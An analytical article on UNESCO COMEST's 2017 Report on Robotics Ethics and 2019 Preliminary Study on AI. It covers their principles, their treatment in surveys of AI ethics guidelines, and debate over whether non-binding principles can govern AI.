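# Reception and critique of UNESCO COMEST's reports on robotics and AI ethics

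## What the two COMEST reports say

The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST, from its French name) is an expert panel that advises UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. COMEST adopted its Report on Robotics Ethics (the 2017 report) on 14 September 2017. Its Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the 2019 study) is dated 26 February 2019 and was an early step toward the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021 (the 2021 Recommendation). Both COMEST documents appeared while governments, companies and universities were publishing many ethical guidelines for AI.

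### The commission and the standing of its advice

UNESCO decided to create COMEST in 1997, according to the chemist Leiv Sydnes's *COMEST* (2021), and UNESCO's Executive Board adopted the commission's statutes in May 1998. The *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998) give the commission 18 members from fields such as science, engineering, law, philosophy, religion and politics. UNESCO's Director-General appoints them for four years, renewable once, and they serve in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their countries. The commission's role is limited to advising UNESCO and other decision-makers, detecting "the early signs of risk situations" and promoting dialogue between scientists, policymakers and the public. After each session, it sends its report and recommendations to the Director-General, who passes the results to UNESCO's governing bodies.

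Marie-Hélène Parizeau, a philosopher at Université Laval in Quebec who teaches bioethics and environmental ethics, was President of COMEST when its working groups drafted both reports. Dhillon Marty's *Marie-Helene Parizeau*, a short biography, dates her presidency from 2015. ScholarLink's *Dr. Marie Hélène Parizeau*, a commercial profile, gives exact dates of September 2015 to December 2019. The profile would be weak evidence alone, but its dates fit the rest of the record. COMEST elects its President at each ordinary session and held one in September 2015, and University of Twente's *UNESCO World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST)* lists the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek as chair from 2019 to 2021.

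Soft law guides conduct, but no court or regulator can enforce it. A review for the Council of Europe (2020) classifies AI ethics guidelines as soft law. According to UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working paper for the experts who drafted the 2021 Recommendation, states do not ratify a UNESCO recommendation. UNESCO invites them to apply it and to report, generally every four years, on what they have done. A COMEST report has even less backing, since no government has voted for it. Both COMEST reports carry a disclaimer that the text does not claim to be exhaustive and does not necessarily represent the views of UNESCO's member states.

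Both reports also take a principle-based approach, guiding technology by general values instead of detailed rules. For example, people applying the principle that robots should do no harm must work out for themselves what it requires of a robot arm, whereas a detailed rule might cap the arm's speed when a worker is within a metre of it.

### The 2017 report on robotics

COMEST's work on robots began with a concern about weapons. According to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*, the initiative came from Pugwash, a movement of scientists concerned with war and disarmament whose president sits on the commission ex officio. The COMEST report's account of its own history, also available in Latvian in UNESCO's *COMEST ziņojums par robotikas ētiku* (2017), begins with a discussion at a session in July 2012. A workshop in Birmingham on robots in surveillance, policing and warfare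 followed in March 2013. COMEST set up a working group in September 2015, which met in Paris in May 2016 and at Parizeau's university in March 2017. That June the group sent a draft to the full commission and to UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee for comment, and COMEST adopted the revised text in September. Four of the report's thirteen recommendations concern drones or weapons.

COMEST identifies four features of modern robots: they move, they sense and act on their surroundings, they communicate, and they have some autonomy, meaning that they can act without direct outside control. Its argument, however, rests on the distinction between deterministic and cognitive robots. A deterministic robot follows a program that fixes its behaviour, so engineers can in principle predict what it will do, though it may be very complex and run with little or no supervision. A cognitive robot learns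 from experience, from human teachers and on its own, and recalibrates its algorithms as it learns, so engineers can estimate its behaviour only statistically. John Finney (2019), a physicist who sat on the commission as deputy for the president of Pugwash, summarises the concern: outside the environments that a cognitive robot met while learning, its behaviour is essentially random and "can be potentially catastrophic".

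The word "deterministic" can mislead here, because COMEST is concerned with whether programmers can predict what a machine will do. A trained neural network whose settings no longer change may be deterministic in the mathematical sense, meaning that it always returns the same output for the same input. But the programmer of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do on a street unlike any in its training.

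Responsibility depends on that foresight. If a program fixes what a robot does, investigators can trace a harmful act to the program and the company that supplied it, but they may be unable to trace learned behaviour to any code someone wrote or decision someone made. The 2017 report includes a three-row table that sorts machines by the kind of decision involved and lists a responsible party and a form of regulation for each kind.

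| How the robot's decision comes about | Human involvement | Technology | Who is responsible | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a finite set of options, by strict preset criteria | Criteria built into a legal framework | Machine only: deterministic robots | The manufacturer | Legal: standards, national and international law |
| From a range of options, with room for flexibility under a preset policy | People delegate the decision to the robot | Machine only: cognitive robots | Designer, manufacturer, seller, user | Codes of practice for engineers and users; the precautionary principle |
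| Through interaction between human and machine | A human controls the robot's decisions | A human can take over where the robot could cause serious harm or death | Human beings | Moral |

Responsibility is fairly easy to assign when a simple factory robot causes harm. COMEST's history of robotics describes Unimate, an early industrial robot that carried castings and welded them to car bodies at a General Motors plant, following a program on a magnetic drum. If such an arm swung the wrong way and injured a worker, investigators could read the program, find the faulty instruction or missing safety stop, and compare the machine with the standards in force. The manufacturer would be responsible, and existing law would cover most of the case.

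A self-driving car is a harder case because it falls under all three rows at once. COMEST recommends that engineers identify the functions a car must have, such as protecting its users' privacy, and implement them with deterministic algorithms, so that existing law can apply to them as it does to computers. But the driving itself is learned, and even if the learning algorithm's goals are transparent, nobody can predict the car's choices, because they depend on its particular history. For the resulting damage, COMEST suggests something like the insurance that covers natural disasters, though it refuses to treat every unforeseen result as an act of God. Where a decision may lead to a death, as in an unavoidable crash, it says the car's autonomy should be limited and the human driver should be fully responsible, whether the driver decides alone, follows the car's advice or hands the decision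 back to the car. In a real crash the driver would have only a second or two to choose, so this responsibility seems more formal than real.

The table has two other weaknesses. First, it assigns responsibility for cognitive robots to four parties without dividing it between them, although COMEST observes elsewhere in the 2017 report that sharing responsibility among designers, engineers, manufacturers, investors, sellers and users seems to leave nobody really responsible. COMEST proposes forecasting a technology's effects as precisely as possible and treating its introduction as a social experiment that calls for great caution, but neither remedy establishes whom a court should hold liable. Second, the regulation column lists law for the factory arm but "moral" for machines that might kill someone. The accompanying text is firmer, since COMEST wants legal measures alongside codes and guidelines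 for cognitive machines and bases its case against autonomous weapons partly on international law.

COMEST then sets out seven values and principles, with human responsibility as the thread that joins them.

- Human dignity. Alliance VITA, a French bioethics association, quotes the English text: "Dignity is inherent to human beings, not to machines or robots."
- Autonomy, which covers a person's freedom to refuse a robot's supervision and also people's dependence on one another, on animals and on the environment.
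- Privacy, a pressing matter for machines that gather data through sensors wherever they go.
- Do no harm, which COMEST calls "a red line for robots".
- Responsibility, which robots cannot bear. It stays with the designer, manufacturer, seller, user and state, and people must keep ways of controlling the machine, such as traceability and an off-switch.
- Beneficence, or doing good, in proportion to the purpose and with regard for cultural differences.
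- Justice, meaning attention to inequality, lost jobs and discrimination.

In discussing responsibility, COMEST invokes the precautionary principle, the subject of a separate report it published in 2005. The principle applies to harm that is morally unacceptable and scientifically plausible but uncertain, and it requires action to avoid or reduce that harm before it is proven. Harm counts as unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without regard to the human rights of those affected. COMEST thinks the principle is especially relevant to robots with deep learning, because their makers cannot program their decisions in advance. The principle adds substance to the second row of the table, beyond a call for codes of conduct.

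COMEST holds that technologies change the standards by which people judge them. Google's camera-equipped glasses affected what people understood by privacy. Care robots may change what people value in care, and teaching robots may change what they regard as a good education. COMEST concedes that nobody had yet studied this effect directly for robots. If it is right, the seven values cannot be a fixed standard for judging robots, and designers have to monitor how robots affect the values as well as the users. COMEST therefore recommends that developers introduce new robots in small, closely monitored settings and use the results to inform design, regulation and public debate.

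Most of the other civilian recommendations are broad. COMEST wants roboticists to have codes of ethics that they keep up to date, and engineers to consider ethics from the start of design, a method known as value sensitive design. It asks states, professional bodies and schools to prepare retraining for workers whom robots displace. Other recommendations cover gender stereotypes in toy robots and sex robots, a robot's environmental impact over its life, and further work on the internet of things. The recommendations on policing are much more specific. COMEST says that representatives of the public, not the police, should set the policy for police drones. Officers should fly them only with a warrant, in an emergency, or where they have specific grounds to expect evidence of a particular crime. The drones should carry no weapons, including non-lethal ones.

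On remotely piloted armed drones, COMEST finds a strong moral principle against an armed robot killing a human being, in addition to the legal problems. Its reasons are that one side can kill without risk to itself, that the target of a planned killing gets no hearing, and that cheap, safe warfare makes it easier to start a war. It asks states to reconsider the practice, as they did with landmines and with chemical and biological weapons.

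COMEST takes a firmer position on autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision. Finney reports its conclusion that deploying them would violate international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and break the principle that "machines should not make life or death decisions about humans". The weapons cannot tell combatants from civilians or keep force in proportion. COMEST considers it dangerous to count on future improvements in machines that kill and that nobody can fully predict. Its main recommendation is that humans keep control over weapon systems and the use of force, and that states urgently settle what kind and degree of control this requires.

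COMEST recommends keeping humans in control of autonomous weapons. In discussing the do-no-harm principle, it asks whether armed drones and autonomous weapons should be banned, and its legal argument points towards a ban on use. British Pugwash overstates the text when it summarises the recommendations as including a complete prohibition on developing and using autonomous weapons.

### The 2019 study on artificial intelligence

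The second report took less time and followed a more official process. In August 2018 UNESCO asked COMEST for a preliminary study on AI, and a working group larger than the commission's usual ones finished it in about six months. A UNESCO press release of 6 March 2019, carried in UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019), announced that the study recommended a standard-setting instrument and would go to the Executive Board in April. The study then served as the technical basis for debate at UNESCO's General Conference in November 2019, where member states asked for a recommendation, the form COMEST had preferred to a declaration.

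In the study, COMEST treats AI as a cognitive technology that imitates functions of human intelligence such as perception, learning, reasoning, language use and creative work. People use these functions to teach, do research, make art and report the news, which are activities in UNESCO's fields of education, science, culture and communication. UNESCO therefore has a reason to treat AI as a subject in its own right, whereas robots had been one more technology on the commission's list. In education, one issue is what people still need to learn once machines do some cognitive tasks. Scientists may get accurate predictions from a system without an explanation they can understand. Culture raises questions about the authorship of machine-made art and the fate of smaller languages, and communication raises the problem of disinformation. COMEST also covers peace, sustainability, gender equality and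 the particular position of Africa, as UNESCO notes in its 2020 working paper.

For the future instrument COMEST proposed twelve generic principles, which it drew from existing conventions and literature:

- human rights: AI should conform to international human rights standards
- inclusiveness: AI should avoid bias, allow for diversity and not open a new digital divide
- flourishing: AI should improve the quality of life
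- autonomy: AI should respect human autonomy, which requires human control at all times
- explainability: a system should offer some insight into how it works
- transparency: the data used in training should be open to view
- awareness and literacy: citizens need a basic understanding of algorithms
- responsibility: developers and companies should take ethics into account as they build
- accountability: there should be a way to attribute AI-driven decisions to someone
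- democracy: the development and use of AI should follow democratic principles
- good governance: governments should report regularly on their use of AI in policing, intelligence and security
- sustainability: the benefits of AI have to be weighed against the environmental cost of producing it

Privacy and doing no harm, two of the seven values in the 2017 report, have no entry of their own among the twelve principles of the 2019 study. Autonomy and responsibility appear in both lists, but the meaning of autonomy has changed. In the 2017 report it concerned a person's freedom to refuse a robot and people's dependence on one another, while in the 2019 study it requires control over the machine. The 2019 study also no longer sorts machines by type of decision, and applies its principles alike to a spam filter and to a system that helps decide who goes to prison.

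## How the reports were cited and counted

Few sources appear to discuss either COMEST report in detail. The 2017 report appears in the academic literature mainly as one of 84 documents in a survey of AI ethics guidelines, which does not include the 2019 study. A few campaign groups and at least one philosopher of robot rights also used the 2017 report, mostly for single passages.

### The survey of 84 guidelines

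Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), of ETH Zurich, asked in *Artificial Intelligence* whether the many organisations publishing AI guidelines agreed with one another. They carried out a scoping review, a method for mapping a scattered literature. No single database of guidelines existed, so they searched in stages. They found 68 documents on four web pages that listed AI ethics resources, and kept 27 after removing duplicates and ineligible items. Six Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", run in a private browser window to limit the effect of their own search history, added 28. They found 17 more through mentions in the texts and reference lists of the documents they had, and the last 12 by watching for new publications until 23 April 2019.

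A document qualified if an institution had issued it, it dealt with AI and took a moral position, and it was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the researchers could read. Documents about robots qualified if they mentioned AI as part of robotics. Laws, official standards and academic articles were excluded. Companies issued 19 of the 84 documents, government agencies 18, and intergovernmental or supranational bodies such as UNESCO eight. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

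One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the tags into themes and merged those that overlapped, until eleven principles remained. The second researcher was included to reduce individual bias, but the paper gives no figure for how often the two agreed. The table below lists how many documents mention each principle and the points for which Jobin and colleagues cite the 2017 report.

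| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Points for which the survey cites the 2017 report |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | none |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | AI's effect on the labour market; government action as a remedy |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | harm as bodily harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | promoting diversity; humans alone are ultimately responsible |
| Privacy | 47 | a link between privacy and trust |
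| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | none |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | a right to relationships with other human beings |
| Trust | 28 | none |
| Sustainability | 14 | none |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity belongs to humans and not to robots |
| Solidarity | 6 | none |

The first five principles each appear in more than half of the documents. Jobin and colleagues describe this as an emerging convergence, though no principle appears in all 84. The cut-off of half matters a little, since beneficence missed it by only two documents.

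The agreement weakened when they compared what the documents meant. They found that guidelines naming the same principle differed over:

- what it means: autonomy is a freedom to flourish in some documents and a freedom from surveillance or manipulation in others
- why it matters: transparency may serve to reduce harm, to satisfy the law or to win trust
- whom or what it concerns: responsibility may fall on developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry
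- how to put it into practice: data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly propose audits to achieve transparency, while companies mostly propose technical solutions

Principles can also conflict. Gathering a larger and more varied dataset to make a system less biased may reduce people's control over their personal data. Two developers who accept both fairness and privacy could make opposite choices in that case, and the survey found no agreement on which principle should come first.

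COMEST's own documents differ in the same way over autonomy, which included the freedom to refuse a robot in 2017 and meant control over the machine in 2019. A survey that included both documents would probably count both under freedom and autonomy, even though the two meanings require different protections, such as a right for a care-home resident to refuse to be watched by a robot and a working switch for an operator who has to stop a machine.

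### What the survey recorded of the 2017 report

Jobin and colleagues found 17 documents by following citations, including the 2017 report. Their Google search was unlikely to bring it up, because every search phrase contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and the report's title mentions only robotics. Another document on their list had referred to it, which is a small sign that other people working on guidelines knew of the report.

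As with several other long documents, they coded only part of the report, the "Recommendations" section, which contains the seven values and the thirteen specific recommendations. They cited the report in eight passages across six of the eleven principles. None of the eight concerns beneficence, although it is one of COMEST's seven values, so the citations are examples and not a full index of what COMEST wrote.

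On responsibility, the survey cites COMEST's 2017 report as one of six documents for the view that humans should always be the only ones ultimately responsible for what a technology does. The others include the British research council's principles of robotics and a list from UNI Global, an international trade union federation. For the opposing view, that AI should be held accountable much as a person would be, the survey cites only a document from the software company Sage. Its discussion does not mention the table in which COMEST matched kinds of robot to kinds of responsibility.

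Dignity is the clearest example of how Jobin and colleagues' survey counted a COMEST passage. COMEST stated that only humans have dignity and concluded that nobody should confuse robots with humans, even if an android looks seductively human or a cognitive robot can learn more than any individual person. In the English extract that Alliance VITA reproduces, COMEST adds that robots are products of human creativity and still need technical support and maintenance. Jobin and colleagues file this passage under dignity, a principle they find in 13 documents. They report that guidelines leave dignity undefined, apart from one specification that it belongs to humans but not to robots, and they cite only COMEST for this exception.

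Their summary is accurate, but the count groups COMEST's statement with quite different ones. Other guidelines require AI to preserve or even increase human dignity. COMEST's statement defines who has dignity, which gives little help to an engineer who wants to know whether a care robot may lift a patient without asking. The survey also omits COMEST's practical worry that people may mistake a capable or lifelike machine for a person.

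### The discussion of moral status

Jobin and colleagues coded only the recommendations, leaving out the 210 numbered paragraphs before them. Those paragraphs include a discussion of whether robots could have moral status, meaning that they would matter morally for their own sake, not just for their usefulness. In UNESCO's published text, this discussion is much more open than the passage on dignity.

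COMEST first considers the view that moral status depends on rationality. It accepts that robots have some kind of rationality, since they carry out complex cognitive tasks on their own, but finds it counter-intuitive to call them persons while they lack free will, intentions, self-awareness and a sense of personal identity.

On a utilitarian view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Existing robots lack this capacity, and COMEST notes that some authors think only organic beings can have it. But researchers are working on artificial emotions for social robots, and COMEST does not know where that work will lead. It therefore does not rule out that future robots could have feelings, and so have moral status or at least some kind of moral rights.

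A robot might also gain moral status through its relationships with people. COMEST finds this idea intuitive but risky, because people readily attribute human qualities to objects. Soldiers, for example, have wept over lost bomb-disposal robots. COMEST adds that such attachment need not rest on a mistake, since objects unlike humans can also acquire meaning and deserve protection, as many of UNESCO's cultural heritage sites do.

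COMEST also separates moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly, from moral patients, whom others can treat rightly or wrongly. Most adults are both, while a baby is only a patient. A robot that could make moral decisions for itself would be an agent. COMEST is less sure that it would be a patient, because it is unclear what would count as wronging a robot that has no emotions. Even so, COMEST expects highly intelligent robots to change ideas about moral status at least as much as the animal rights movement did.

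None of this strictly contradicts the passage on dignity. Many people believe that a dog has moral status but not human dignity, and COMEST could take the same view of a robot that suffers. Still, the passage describes robots as tools or mediators, which would be an odd description of something in pain. Someone who knew the 2017 report only through the survey would think COMEST had a settled view of what robots are, when it had left much of the question open.

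### Later surveys and what a count can show

The 2019 study is not on the list of 84, so its twelve principles were not counted. It is dated eight weeks before the search ended, and the list includes a statement on AI in radiology with the same date as the study. The twelve principles include transparency, which is not among the seven values of the 2017 report. The study also dealt with the position of Africa, one of the regions that Jobin and colleagues found under-represented in the debate.

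Later surveys differed over whether robotics belonged to their subject. Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist who criticised AI ethics guidelines for their lack of enforcement, evaluated about twenty. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) reports that he left out documents more than five years old, most national and corporate ones, and those on data or robotics instead of AI. The exclusion of robotics documents rules out the 2017 report. It would not by itself rule out the 2019 study, but Hagendorff also kept only documents that he judged relevant to international debate.

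Hagendorff then found that guidelines paid too little attention to autonomous weapons, among other subjects. These weapons are robots as well as a major concern in AI ethics, and the 2017 report gives them a prominent place, so his finding may partly reflect his decision to treat robotics as a separate field. Corrêa and colleagues report a similar lesson from a survey of 36 documents by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, which also left robotics aside.

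Corrêa and colleagues used a broader sample. They started from two existing collections, of 167 and 90 documents, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more, with "Robotics Ethics" among their search terms. They ended up with 200 documents from 37 countries and identified 17 principles in them. Both COMEST documents seem eligible by these criteria, but that does not establish that either is among the 200. Including them would hardly change the results, because each document accounts for only half a percentage point.

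Ienca and Vayena, two of the three researchers who conducted the 2019 survey, reviewed soft law on AI for a committee of the Council of Europe in *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020). They already knew the 2017 report, so if they included it again, that would not be independent evidence that it had found readers.

Inclusion in a survey is weak evidence of a document's influence. It shows that researchers found the document and judged that it took a moral position on AI. Such counts give every document the same weight, whether it is a company's web page or a long report by an international commission, and whether or not anybody followed it. Responsibility appears in 60 of the 84 documents, or 71.4 per cent. Without the 2017 report, it would appear in 59 of 83, or 71.1 per cent.

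Agreement between documents does not show that one shaped another either. Medical ethicists had taught four of COMEST's seven values (autonomy, beneficence, doing no harm and justice) as a set for decades, so a later guideline with the same four may not have drawn on COMEST. Better evidence would be a later document that borrowed something distinctive, such as the contrast between deterministic and cognitive robots, or an institution that acted on COMEST's advice. The 2019 study had the clearer effect by that standard, since it informed the debate in which UNESCO's member states asked for the 2021 Recommendation, but the survey includes the 2017 report instead.

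### Readers outside the surveys

The peace campaign group British Pugwash publicised the 2017 report on 23 October that year, less than six weeks after COMEST adopted it, and filed the announcement under headings that included "Remote Control Weaponry". The announcement describes the report as a document about armed robots and the changing nature of warfare, and does not mention care, education or work.

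Pugwash is not an independent judge, however, because it prompted the report and has a seat on the commission. According to British Pugwash, John Finney filled that seat as a deputy from 2012 to 2017, which covered the time between COMEST's first discussion of the subject and the final text. The group's overstated summary of the advice on autonomous weapons is therefore poor evidence of how the wider peace movement read the report. Responses from peace groups that had no part in the work would be better evidence, but they are hard to find.

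Bioethics groups were more interested in the line between people and machines. Gènéthique's *UNESCO’s ethics commission publishes a report on robotics*, a short news summary, highlights COMEST's remark that robots blur that line. Alliance VITA quotes the passages on dignity, doing no harm and human responsibility. It adds that they match recommendations European and national authorities were then preparing, under which robots should not be independent of human control. It does not quote the passage on robots that might feel.

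Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética's *UNESCO science experts explore robots’ rights*, an item on the website of a UNESCO chair in bioethics in Barcelona, quotes the preliminary draft's version of that passage: "one should not exclude the possibility of future robots’ sentience". COMEST kept the substance of this point in the final version. The Barcelona item and Alliance VITA's notice both quote COMEST accurately, but readers of the notice alone would have learned that robots must never be confused with humans, without learning from the item that they might one day have moral status.

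*What do we owe to intelligent robots?* argues that humans must grant robots moral rights once robots become full ethical agents, capable of moral reasoning and decisions. A footnote quotes COMEST's preliminary draft for its account of a proposal before a European Parliament committee to give the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons".

COMEST's distinction between agents and patients matters to the argument about robot rights. If a robot can reason about right and wrong but feels nothing, it is hard to say how anyone could wrong it. A defender of robot rights could reply that people also wrong each other without causing pain, by breaking promises or overriding reasoned choices. A robot that was a full ethical agent would make choices that others could override.

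## Whether non-binding principles can govern AI

Critics of AI ethics guidelines have built a general case against principles that nobody can enforce. It rests on four claims:

- People who accept the same principle often mean different things by it.
- A list of principles gives no answer when two of them conflict.
- People rarely change what they do unless breaking a rule costs them something.
- Voluntary commitments delay binding law, because they give legislators a reason not to act.

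If all four are true, non-binding principles do harm, since they achieve little themselves and keep out laws that could achieve more.

Two of the main critics, Mittelstadt and Hagendorff, do not mention COMEST. Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) refers to the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues counted, so the 2017 report falls within its subject, but its sharpest criticism is of industry-sponsored codes. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) examines 21 guidelines from governments, researchers and companies, none of them from COMEST. Both critiques apply to COMEST only where its reports share the faults they describe.

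### Agreement on words

Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine because many AI guidelines resemble the four principles of medical ethics. He argues that doctors can work with such general principles because they share the aim of helping the patient and their profession has centuries of norms about good practice. Ethics committees also turn principles into decisions, and a negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise. AI developers have much less of this. Doctors who disagree about what would benefit a patient are still trying to help the same person, but an insurer that buys a system to set its prices and a customer who has to pay them may want opposite things from a "fair" algorithm.

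Words such as fairness and dignity conceal political disagreements that emerge only when somebody tries to apply the words. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not justify the rules that people derive from it. Even if everyone accepts that AI should be fair, a developer still has to defend choosing one statistical test of fairness over another. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines use the same words differently, but Mittelstadt's point would hold even if every guideline defined its words in the same way.

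This objection applies only partly to the 2017 report, in which COMEST states that killing from a distance is incompatible with human dignity. A government that flies armed drones could endorse human dignity but reject that conclusion, and the disagreement would be visible because COMEST stated the conclusion explicitly. The objection applies more strongly to the 2019 study, because COMEST states its twelve principles briefly and applies few of them to a particular machine.

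Vague wording also has advantages for an organisation whose members include most of the world's states. COMEST cites a 2012 survey in which 34 per cent of European respondents wanted to ban robots from education, and it reports that people in Japan and South Korea seem more accepting of them. A single detailed rule on classroom robots would not suit all of these places. Mittelstadt grants that ambiguity can, at best, let people adapt a requirement to its setting, but he complains that most guidelines leave this work to developers.

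### Conflicts between values

Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued in 2019 that lists of principles are of limited use when values conflict, and that ethicists should study those tensions directly. Mittelstadt likewise observes that no ranking of principles is universally accepted.

COMEST knew of such conflicts, noting in its 2017 report that recording devices in automated cars could help establish who was liable for a crash but could also violate privacy and data protection rights. A manufacturer deciding whether to log every journey would learn from COMEST that responsibility and privacy both matter, but not which should take priority.

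COMEST also discusses the ethics that engineers might program into a robot. It reports that researchers usually regard the writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not injure people, must obey them and must protect itself, as too general, potentially contradictory and unusable in real life. Yet later in the report it cites the same laws as a valid statement of the do-no-harm principle. It does not consider whether its own seven values might have the same faults as guidance for human engineers.

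Still, a list of values can be useful without a ranking. Many constitutions protect both free speech and privacy without saying which comes first, and judges weigh them case by case. A legislature could deal with the car similarly by requiring the recorder to keep only the last 30 seconds before a crash and to release them only to an investigator. This would preserve most of the privacy and the evidence. Judges and legislators can settle such conflicts because others have to follow their decisions. COMEST offers ways to think through a conflict, including small trials, public debate and questions about a robot's purpose, but it doesn't name a body to decide it.

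### Conduct without sanctions

Hagendorff concludes that ethical guidelines mostly do not affect decisions in AI development. Someone who ignores them risks a damaged reputation or expulsion from a professional body, but he considers both threats weak. Mittelstadt points out that an expelled software engineer can keep working, because most countries require no licence.

COMEST observed in its 2017 report that robotics was becoming a very profitable business and that people had often seen codes of conduct and ethical guidelines as a hindrance to research and development. It also noted that in 2007 the South Korean government set up a group to write a charter on robot ethics and a Japanese ministry began work on guidelines for robots. A decade later, COMEST could not tell whether either had been finished. It nevertheless made codes of ethics for roboticists its first specific recommendation,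 and asked universities to teach them.

In an experiment reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body that COMEST lists among those with well-developed codes. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told 34 of the students and 56 of the professionals that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

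All the participants then read 11 short scenarios, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted online or from an earlier study of business ethics. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one scenario, a developer could either stay late at the office or copy data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home. Among the students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code chose to stay, as did 32 of the 34 who had not seen it. For the professionals, the figures were 41 of 49 and 47 of 56, or 84 per cent in both groups. The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for either students or professionals.

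Hagendorff concludes from this that the effectiveness of codes is almost zero and that they do not change the behaviour of professionals. That conclusion is too strong. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the text of a code adds to a general appeal to ethics. In scenarios such as the one about the hard drive, nearly everyone chose the same answer, which left little room for the code to have an effect. The groups were also small. In a scenario about the duty to report a problem, 71 per cent of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 59 per cent of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results, and that they measured intentions rather than actions.

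More importantly, neither group faced any penalty. The experiment is reasonable evidence that giving a new employee a code does little by itself, but it did not test whether a penalty would have done more. Mittelstadt cites better evidence on that point, a meta-analysis of research on unethical behaviour at work. Merely having a code had no discernible effect, but codes did have an effect where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. An employer can do both without any new law, so a code can work without being legally binding.

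McNamara and colleagues also found a hint that knowing about a real case might influence engineers more than a code does. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to meet emission limits only during inspectors' tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards was willing to write such software, but some of the other students were. Students who follow the news may be more scrupulous, but it is also plausible that people remember a vivid case longer than a principle. If so, COMEST's descriptions of particular robots may affect engineers' decisions more than its list of values.

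Elizabeth Seger defends high-level principles in AI ethics mainly for their influence on the culture of AI development, and less for any rules that people derive from them. That influence might take years, and a single questionnaire could not detect it. Seger's defence is therefore hard to refute, but governments also have little evidence to justify relying on it.

### Principles and the making of law

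Ethics washing means publishing ethical commitments in order to look responsible or to avoid regulation. In 2018, Ben Wagner described this use of ethics as an escape from regulation. Hagendorff similarly argues that industry guidelines encourage legislators to believe that companies can govern themselves and that specific laws are unnecessary. His example is the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He says companies can point to their membership whenever they want to deflect calls for legal regulation.

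This charge does not fit COMEST well. COMEST sells no products, and it repeatedly calls for laws in its 2017 report. It wants states to license private drones and make it illegal to arm household ones. It also wants police forces to keep drone images only where they may contain evidence of a crime or bear on an investigation or trial, and to submit their drone use to public audit. A company would find it hard to use these passages to argue against regulating robotics.

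A government might still misuse a UNESCO text as a company misuses its own code, by pointing to its endorsement of the principles when citizens ask for a law. Recent African experience suggests, however, that soft law and legislation can develop together. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count about 13 African countries that had introduced AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, mostly as soft law. They describe the African Union's 2024 strategy as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument. In Nigeria, four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024.

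One of the Nigerian bills shows a different danger, which is that legislators may turn principles into law but leave them vague. The bill lists principles much like those in international guidelines, including human rights, transparency, fairness and accountability, and it provides for penalties. But Okolo and Raji find that it lacks comprehensive legal requirements and technical specifications, and that, unlike the European Union's AI Act, it does not sort AI systems by level of risk. A court would have to work out what a developer must do to be "fair" before it could punish anyone for failing to do it. The table in the 2017 report would help a drafter more than the twelve principles of the 2019 study, because it at least distinguishes between kinds of machine.

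Mittelstadt writes that the principled approach could count as a success if the debate on AI ethics led to a regulatory framework that gave developers clear duties towards users.

### The choice between a declaration and a recommendation

In its 2019 study, COMEST advised UNESCO on the form of a future instrument. It warned that a declaration could produce "general, abstract and non-binding principles", and it preferred a recommendation with a mechanism for states to report on what they had done. COMEST thus anticipated much of what critics wrote that year.

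A recommendation is not binding either, because states do not ratify it and UNESCO only invites them to apply it. UNESCO's constitution does require states to submit a new recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year, but those authorities do not have to act on it.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is more useful in practice than a bare declaration of principles would have been, because of its detail and follow-up. UNESCO's 2020 working paper planned for policy actions as well as principles, addressed mainly to governments, and for help to states in carrying them out. UNESCO expected the states' reports to reveal gaps, obstacles, new risks and good practice. The Recommendation accordingly combines values, principles and actions, and is meant to give societies a basis for accepting or rejecting AI technologies.

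At the usual four-year interval, the first reports would be due around 2025. But governments write these reports themselves, and a state that uses face recognition against its critics is unlikely to report it candidly. UNESCO also offers governments a readiness assessment, which examines whether a country's laws, institutions and infrastructure are prepared for AI. An official can learn from it, for example, that no agency has the power to inspect an algorithm that a ministry uses to allocate benefits. But the number of countries that complete an assessment measures only cooperation with UNESCO. Evidence of an effect would be a law that a country passed because of a gap the assessment had found, or a system that an agency withdrew.

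### A treaty and a set of dated promises

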